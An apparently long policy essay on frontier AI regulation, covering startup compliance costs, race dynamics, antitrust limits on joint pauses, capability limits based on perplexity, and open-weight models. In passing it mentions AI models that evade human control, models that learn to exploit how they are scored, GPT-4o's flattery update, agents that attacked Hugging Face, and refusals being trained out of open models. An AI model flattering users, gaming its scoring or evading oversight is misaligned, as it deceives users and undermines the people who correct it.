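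AEI's alternative has problems too. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S*, a version posted on the forum LessWrong, used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to estimate compliance hours by prompting them to act as compliance officers. The resulting cost estimates were consistently much higher than the official ones. Officials may have overlooked some of the work, or the models' estimates may reflect very thorough compliance departments. Only records from companies that have complied could show which explanation is right.

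Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, at $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. For a startup with annual revenue of $20 million, that would be 1% to 3% of revenue each year. The bill would have covered many kinds of companies that use software to make important decisions about people. Rinehart's estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of SB 53, which covers only frontier developers.

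Europe had a similar dispute in 2021. A study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that setting up a quality management system for AI classed as high-risk under the EU's proposed law would cost a company without one €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that receives money from technology companies, used figures from the study to warn that a small business could pay up to €400,000. CEPS researchers objected that many companies already had such a system and would not pay for it again. Both sides had an interest in the answer, because the Commission had proposed the law and the center's funders would have to obey it.

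These estimates concern rules on how businesses use AI or data, which many startups do. This is a problem for Perault's advice to regulate the use of AI but not its development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so, because they raise costs for everyone who adopts AI. A duty on ten developers may be expensive for each of them without affecting thousands of startups, while even a cheap duty on 50,000 businesses would fall on many startups.

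### What happened under the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations collect and use personal data. It gives small companies little relief, so it is a useful test of what happens when a law applies to nearly everybody.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. A week after it did, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, and market concentration rose by 17% on an index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

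Websites could be liable for what their suppliers did with visitors' data, so they had a reason to keep the suppliers they trusted most. The small suppliers' own compliance costs may therefore not have been the main cause. The overall changes disappeared by the end of 2018, although they lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study is strong evidence that a privacy law can quickly favour large companies, but weaker evidence that the advantage lasts.

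The results for mobile apps are starker. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the law, and found that new app launches fell by half in the following quarters. Many apps have hardly any users, so a count of exits could exaggerate the loss. To account for this, they also modelled demand, and estimated that the law would eventually reduce both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third. They reason that nobody can predict which new app will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. The estimate does not include the value of better privacy, and other changes in the app store during 2018 may explain some of the exits.

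Neither result applies directly to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. An app maker with two employees had to obey the GDPR, but an equivalent AI startup would have no duties under these laws. The app study's result also depends on millions of cheap attempts to make apps, whereas few companies try to train a frontier model because it is so expensive.

The behaviour of the websites is more relevant, because customers can pressure an exempt company. A bank might refuse to buy a model from a developer without a published safety framework or outside audit, even if the law requires neither. The startup would then have to pay for both or lose the sale. The state laws make this less likely than the GDPR did, because they don't make the bank responsible for its supplier's failures. The European studies apply more closely to the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens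 job applicants, because those rules cover startups too.

### Costs that reach exempt startups

Startups complain most often about having to follow different laws in different states. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the bill, accepts that a patchwork of laws could drive small developers out of business but says that SB 53 adds no rules for them. That is almost true of the final law, though differences between states are still a nuisance for a handful of companies. A small developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report a serious incident within 15 days in California but within 72 hours in New York, a difference listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan add that states could count training compute differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's does not.

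A startup that sells a hiring tool or a chatbot has a better complaint, because it may face separate state laws on those products. The FRONTIER Act would do little to help, although its sponsors present it as a fix for the patchwork of state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the act would override only state rules on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, and would preserve those on how companies deploy and use AI. This would reduce the number of state laws OpenAI has to follow, but not the number that apply to the maker of a hiring tool.

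Startups can also lose access to a model they depend on. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's export order kept two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days, and startups that had built products on them lost access though they had broken no rule. The order did not come from a frontier safety law. The state laws require developers to publish documents by the time they release a model, but do not make them wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act could cause longer interruptions, since a provisional emergency order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. A startup that can switch to another supplier would survive an interruption more easily than one that has adapted its whole product to a single model.

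Suppliers may pass on their compliance costs to startups, but the amounts are probably small. In the invented example, the company with revenue of $5 billion would recover its $2 million compliance cost by raising prices by 0.04%. A startup that paid it $5 million a year for access would pay $2,000 more. Even if compliance cost the supplier $50 million, the startup's bill would rise by only $50,000, or 1%. Startups would notice that increase, but changes in the price of computing or a supplier's pricing strategy could easily affect them more.

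The last worry is that governments will lower the thresholds once the laws are in place. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, and the National Law Review expects the law's scope to change over time. However, the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. So far, legislators have mostly changed the thresholds in startups' favour. California raised its revenue threshold fivefold, to $500 million, before passing SB 53, and New York replaced a test based on computing with the same revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

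A disaster involving a small developer's model could quickly reverse that trend, and investors may reasonably consider that risk when deciding whether to fund small developers. European startups have more immediate cause for concern, because the EU's AI Office can apply the strictest duties to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations without new legislation.

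## Whether competition makes frontier AI safer or more dangerous

Most American safety laws do not apply to startups, so they would not stop new developers from reaching the frontier. Whether the public should welcome more developers depends on how rivals respond to each other. Companies may test their models more carefully to avoid losing customers, or test them less to release them before a rival does. Economic theory supports both predictions, under different conditions.

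### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the dangerous case as a race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
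4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 know neither team's capability and both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that drops to 0.79 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. Since its AI works about 80% of the time, this adds about 0.8 percentage points to its chance of winning with an AI that works. The drop also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.5 points. The team therefore gains by cutting safety.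 The same is true for the other team, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The race then ends in disaster half the time, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at 0.8.

In general, teams that know nothing about capability choose s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. Five teams with the same μ and e choose 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. A small cut in safety adds as much to a team's chance of winning against four rivals as against one. But one of five teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. If enmity falls to e = 0.5, the two teams choose full safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%.

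Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster at μ = 1 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

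Adding teams does not always increase risk. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, the weak teams take the risks, but they rarely win against many competitors. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

These percentages follow from the chosen inputs and are not forecasts. In the model, the race happens once and there are no customers, courts or regulators, whereas frontier developers release several models a year and have repeatedly overtaken each other. The number n counts only teams that could win, so a thousand startups building products on Claude would not change it. The model is therefore an argument against having many frontier developers, but not against many startups. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the racing but leave fewer companies with more power.

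### When competition rewards care

The opposite prediction depends on the developer having future sales to lose. Suppose a developer can save $50 million by skipping safety tests. Its customers' trust brings in $20 million a year in profit, which it would lose permanently if they found out. If the company discounts future profits by 10% a year, that trust is worth $20 million ÷ 0.1, or $200 million today. With a 50% chance of discovery, skipping the tests has an expected cost of $100 million, so the company runs them. With a 10% chance, the expected cost is only $20 million, so it skips them.

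Competition makes the company careful only under certain conditions:

- Buyers can observe safety. Otherwise the chance of discovery is low, and a careful company cannot charge more than a careless one.
- The company bears the harm, through lost sales or liability, even when the victims are not its customers.
- Reputation lasts. A company that expects AI to transform its market within two years would count only about $40 million of future trust, so even certain discovery would not make it run the tests.

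Frontier AI meets these conditions for some dangers but not for others. A bank will probably notice if a model leaks its account details, but it cannot easily tell whether the model would evade human control, and that failure could harm people who never bought the product. Competition is therefore likely to make models more reliable for users but do much less to prevent catastrophes. Developers' own forecasts also weaken the last condition, because a company that expects AI to soon take over AI research has less reason to protect a reputation it would need in ten years.

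### Rivals in the safety frameworks

Several developers have safety frameworks under which their safeguards can depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause in a footnote. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

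These clauses are based on how much risk each additional model adds. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 5% chance of a serious attack each year. A second unprotected model might raise that to only 5.5%, because attackers already have the first. The second company can argue that expensive safeguards would achieve little, and a third company can say the same. If each new model is slightly more capable than the last, the danger grows at every step, even though no company thinks it added much. This is similar to the repeated small cuts in the race model.

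Still, a company might break a promise to keep up its safeguards whatever rivals do the first time that promise is seriously tested, and OpenAI's clause at least required it to admit publicly that it was relaxing its safeguards. But the clause relied on OpenAI's own judgement of how dangerous its rival's model was, and a company under commercial pressure is badly placed to judge that.

Anthropic's pause commitment is the clearest case of a company changing a safety promise because of competition. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. TIME reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that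 unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly.

Within three years, Anthropic went from promising to stop alone to raising the possibility, in June 2026, of a pause that several developers would make together and verify. The race model would predict this change, including the exception for a developer with a lead, although a company can also blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause.

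Anthropic used such a lead in the spring of 2026. Its Mythos model was far better at cyber operations than earlier models, and the company at first gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. A developer with a close rival would have risked more by delaying a wider release. OpenAI later similarly restricted the first release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request.

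### Testing times and customers' choices

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet its launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some of the company's testers had days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That could be true, because running tests in parallel saves time without making them worse, but automation does not help much with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

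Some staff saw the same pressure from inside. Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Leike then joined Anthropic. Because AI companies compete for researchers, a company that its own safety staff think careless can lose them to a rival, even if its customers never notice the carelessness.

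Customers have sometimes rewarded caution. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. But President Trump punished the refusal by ordering federal agencies, together a large customer, to stop using the company's products. Consumers and the government were both reacting to a public dispute, which is much easier to follow than the quality of a company's safety tests.

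Users reacted less consistently to ChatGPT's flattery. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the chatbot praise bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days after complaints and ridicule. OpenAI admitted that it had released the update because users liked it in trials, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. When the company replaced GPT-4o that August, many users demanded it back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Public complaints got a visible fault fixed quickly, but only after users' preferences in trials had led OpenAI to release it.

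These cases all come from a few companies, and none includes a comparison with a developer that had no rivals, but they fit the theory fairly well. Customers and the press responded to what they could see, while the changes that companies blamed on competition were in testing and internal safeguards, which are mostly hidden from outsiders.

### Which agreements antitrust law forbids

If rivalry weakens safeguards that customers cannot see, developers could agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement automatically, whatever the motive, under the per se rule. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In a November 2025 paper, Felstead applied the law to frontier developers and discussed four kinds of conduct.

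| Conduct | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting output | Developers agree to delay their next models | Per se illegal |
| Fixing prices | Developers agree on a minimum price for their safest models, to pay for safety research | Per se illegal |
| Dividing the market | One developer takes business customers and the other takes consumers | Per se illegal |
| Exchanging sensitive information | Developers reveal launch dates or planned prices while sharing test results | Depends on the information and its effects |

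Most joint safety work would probably be lawful. Felstead thinks attacking each other's models to find faults, sharing incident reports, and building models together for safety tests are unlikely to raise serious concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Since then they have worked with Google to detect Chinese companies that train models on their outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

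Pausing is much riskier, and how risky depends on who decides. Felstead examined four versions from an earlier proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

- Each developer decides on its own to pause. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- Developers sign a contract to pause if one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A court could well treat this as an illegal limit on output.
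- Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. One company's failure would still stop another's work, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

A joint pause may be illegal even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court refused to weigh that danger against the loss of competition. One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision arguably prevents regulators from excusing a slowdown on safety grounds. Evan Miller sees more room for joint safety work than the debate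 suggests, but the ruling makes his view more persuasive for shared tests than for shared delays.

The class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI may produce the first ruling. Subscribers to the companies' chatbots argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules. Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly welcomed Dario Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The companies could reply that publicly approving of an idea is not a commitment to carry it out, and courts do not usually treat similar behaviour by rivals as proof of an agreement.

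Companies fear such suits partly because private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, which left companies less sure what the law allows. In February 2026 the agencies began a joint inquiry into new guidance, which the Mercatus Center welcomed. Companies can also ask either agency for its opinion of a specific plan, though the answer often takes months. The agencies could respond faster, since in 2020 they promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within a week.

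### The Banks and Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the House the same day. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

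U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

- theft, copying or hostile use of a model by a country such as China, where this seriously threatens national security;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee a model or switch it off;
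- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above;
- unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits such a country.

Companies could share information and help each other deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

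If two developers agreed to wait three months before releasing models that can break into power grids, and a customer sued, the companies would have to prove that they probably acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. They could lose this defence over an email in which a sales director welcomed another quarter at the old prices. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the delay by showing that it would probably increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a Chinese developer take the lead.

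In a press release, Sen. Jim Banks presents the bill as a defence against China, saying that American companies must be able to defend themselves together. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people whose institute advised the sponsors, argues more broadly that company lawyers block useful cooperation because the law is unclear and the agencies are slow. It cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which developers share safety information, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models. It adds that several developers might want to give the government more than 30 days to examine their models before release, but that each might fear losing sales if it did so alone.

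The bill's best precedent is a 2015 law that exempted the sharing of information about cyberattacks from antitrust law. It is a good model for the half of the bill that covers sharing information, but it did not let companies agree to delay their products. Such delays are also the part of the bill that could harm customers, through higher prices and worse products.

The bill's safeguards on delays are weaker than its supporters suggest. The Justice Department would receive notice of the plan but would not have to approve it, and the companies would not have to wait for an answer. The notice would be secret, so a customer might not learn of the delay in time to challenge it. The bill also sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The clause that rules out price-fixing, market division and boycotts refers only to sharing information, although a company that used a delay to raise prices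 would struggle to show that safety was its only real purpose. Felstead had suggested a different exemption for pauses, with a process that would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Adding those conditions would address much of the objection to the bill while still allowing a short emergency pause.

### The cartel objection

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objects to the companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he said they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that the two requests together should make everyone suspicious. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree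 to such an exemption.

A slowdown alone would be a poor way to build a cartel. If four leaders stop for six months and a fifth company does not, the fifth gets six months to catch up. The leaders would profit only if something held back everyone else, such as expensive rules or a shortage of computing power. Ferguson's suspicion depends on rules that shut out newcomers, but American state laws on frontier safety mostly exempt newcomers. He would have a stronger case if the leaders controlled the chips, or if they persuaded the government to impose the same slowdown on smaller rivals still catching up.

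An agreement that starts honestly can also turn into collusion. Companies that meet to discuss dangerous capabilities learn when their rivals plan to launch, and they may start to time their own launches around those plans. Madhavi Singh warned that, without regulatory supervision, the group of companies that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos could become a front for an illegal cartel. The warning is not evidence that these companies have colluded.

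Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business lobby, though it invited experts with a wide range of political views. Guidance would be quicker to change than a statute, but it would not stop private lawsuits. It would therefore do more to ease nervousness about joint testing than to reduce the real legal danger of a joint pause.

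### The limits Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

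A limit needs a measurement, and they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For N words (in practice, fragments of words), where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity on some agreed text. The measure is attractive for this purpose because it takes little computation, gives a single number, and tends to fall steadily as developers train models on more data with more computing power.

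Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he made three criticisms of the measure:

- It misses much of what makes models capable. A model that has learned to plan, use tools and check its own work can do far more than an equally good predictor of text that has not.
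- It is easy to game. A developer could, for example, train a model to predict the agreed text badly without making it any worse at writing software.
- It would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. This can add a great deal of ability without improving the prediction of ordinary text.

The last criticism matters most for safety. A limit on perplexity would push developers to compete through reinforcement learning instead, which is where models most often learn to exploit the way they are scored. The public could be left with models that are just as capable but harder to trust. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might prefer a measure that suits its own models, but anyone can check these objections by comparing perplexity with performance on real tasks.

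Perplexity is also only loosely connected to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did. Developers would need other evidence to determine what level of perplexity corresponds to a dangerous lead over people, and the answer could change with each new training method.

A better way to measure models would not remove the legal problem. Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption is plausible for shared tests. But a promise among rivals not to build models above a certain ability would limit what they offer customers, which is close to the pausing contract that Felstead considered most dangerous. The proposal would be legally safer if a government set the limits.

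Developers cannot enforce a limit without knowing how capable their rivals' models are. According to the race model, however, publishing this information before any limit is binding may lead developers in a close race to take more risks. An independent evaluator could avoid this by collecting the information privately and announcing only whether each model was within the limit.

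## Whether open-weight models help or weaken oversight

Limits that a few American companies agree on among themselves would not bind a company that publishes its weights, least of all one in China. Supporters of open weights welcome this, because nobody needs a large developer's permission to use, study or adapt a published model. Regulators worry because they cannot order anyone to withdraw a published model. Both the benefits and the risks depend largely on how capable the open models are.

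### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The margins of error on those two scores overlap, so four months is a rough figure.

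The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months on 16 October, when GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open models on Epoch's cyber index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months. The lower figure came from narrow tasks and the higher one from long exercises, which are more like real attacks.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up. The gap measured by AISI had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap had widened slightly by May, from about three months in October 2025. Estimates also differed for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, released in July. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, thought it had cut the gap to three to five months. Mowshowitz guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*, partly because Moonshot had run every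 test at maximum effort. All these figures leave out the stronger models that closed developers have not released.

Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. In July, Lambert ranked Moonshot third in the world, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Z.ai fifth. OpenAI's open model from August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scores only 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. The American companies that signed July's open letter were therefore defending a kind of model in which the United States was behind China.

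### Prices and the power of large developers

Open models are already popular with developers who can easily switch. In July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But OpenRouter's figures don't include companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are a poor measure of the whole market. One investor predicted to Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of business requests, which is plausible for routine work such as summarising documents.

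The savings are smaller for the most capable open models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) put K3's cost at roughly 40% below its American rivals'. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $15 per million of output. Someone has to pay for the computing whoever owns the weights, and a 40% discount on each token disappears if a model needs two-thirds more tokens for the same job. Early users found K3 wordy, and on one set of word puzzles it cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

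Even modestly cheaper open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI after writing the framework for private governance, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in ever larger models. Lambert agrees that they have this effect but welcomes it, arguing that lower profits leave closed developers with less to spend on the next model, which gives society more time to adapt and more companies a say in what happens. Lambert adds that if closed models get too far ahead, the freedom to customise an open one may not be worth much.

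This pressure applies mainly to prices. It does not give legislators access to what OpenAI knows about its unreleased models or stop OpenAI from lobbying. It may not last, because Chinese developers depend partly on American chips and on training their models on American models' answers. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule on 15 November to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American developers are also blocking the tactics their Chinese rivals have relied on. Anthropic, for example, has made Claude's reasoning harder to copy, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A developer has good reasons to prevent copying, but doing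 so may also weaken its cheapest competitors. Models that are already public would remain available despite these restrictions, even if their makers went bankrupt or Beijing banned future releases.

### What outsiders have learned

Researchers can test an open model in ways that its developer might forbid. In a study published in October 2026, Epoch AI gave the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users of the Firefox browser. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a published fix and work out what was wrong. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

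The finding helps defenders because it shows software makers that a delay they once tolerated has become dangerous. The researchers may not have needed the weights, however. They could have sent the same requests to a closed model, though its safeguards might have blocked them. Published weights are essential for other work, such as studying a model's internal calculations or checking how easily someone can retrain it to be harmful.

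Defenders also use open models directly. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used some to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents. This supports the argument in the July letter, signed by Microsoft and others, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei accepts much of the letter but not its claim that broad access favours defence. In a July statement from Anthropic, he warned that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

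### What oversight loses

Closed developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs to check questions and answers. Someone who downloads a model's weights can train the refusals away and run the model without those programs. Some developers provide little protection to begin with. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called the model's safeguards "mixed". GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting attempts to hijack it.

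Nobody can recall published copies of an open-weight model, so a power to suspend a model, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, would not stop people from using copies already in circulation.

Releasing a model's weights also makes its misuse harder to track. When people run a model on their own computers, no provider sees what they ask it to do. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a developer may never hear of one that involves a downloaded copy. Regulators therefore have little evidence about how often people misuse open models, which makes it hard to show whether the models are dangerous or safe.

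Compute thresholds can miss these models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is just over half the European threshold for the strictest duties and about 6% of the American one. K3 is much larger and may exceed the European threshold. After its release, Ball wondered whether California or the EU would try to make Moonshot comply with their laws. Mowshowitz expected neither to act for now.

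### Attackers with cheap open models

The best recent account of misuse is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers take software that security teams built to test their own defences and connect it to an AI model that carries out the steps of the attack. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that this software is widely available and that attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers.

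The agency did not think the attacks were novel, since none of the weaknesses was new and the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were noisy and therefore easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. One of the post's authors has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature.

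This clearly shows that criminals use open models, but not how much harm the models caused. The agency mentions illegal resellers in the same phrase and does not say how many attackers used each. Without open models, some of these attackers would presumably buy stolen access instead, at a higher price and with some risk that the provider would notice.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to handle this problem in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that the harm people can do with an open model is the wrong quantity to measure. What matters is the marginal risk, meaning the harm that its release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their test has six steps:

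1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose criminals break into 1,000 companies a year with existing tools, and a new open model would raise that to 1,050. The model's marginal risk is the 50 additional break-ins a year, even if the criminals use it for all 1,050.

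Kapoor and his co-authors found that the misuse research they reviewed generally didn't make this comparison. They thought open models added little to the danger of automated searches for software weaknesses, partly because defenders could run the same searches. But they were more worried about fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

Applying the test to the NCSC's account shows why novelty is a poor measure of harm. An old method that becomes ten times cheaper can produce many more victims, so the marginal risk may be substantial even though the attacks were familiar. Estimating that risk would require comparing the number and cost of attacks with and without open models.

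The test also has a weakness, because its baseline moves with each release. If ten releases in a row each add 5% to the number of break-ins, the total rises from 1,000 to about 1,629, although every release looked harmless compared with the one before. Developers' promises to match their safeguards to their rivals' have the same flaw. A government could reduce the problem by comparing each release with a baseline from a fixed date as well as with the previous model.

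The harm added by releasing an open model can rise abruptly as models become more capable. A release adds little if the model only matches tools that criminals already have. But when only selected partners could use Anthropic's Mythos, an open model equally good at hacking would have given everyone else a capability they could not get elsewhere, and almost all the harm they did with it would have been due to the release. The same release a year later might add much less harm if software makers had used the time to fix their products.

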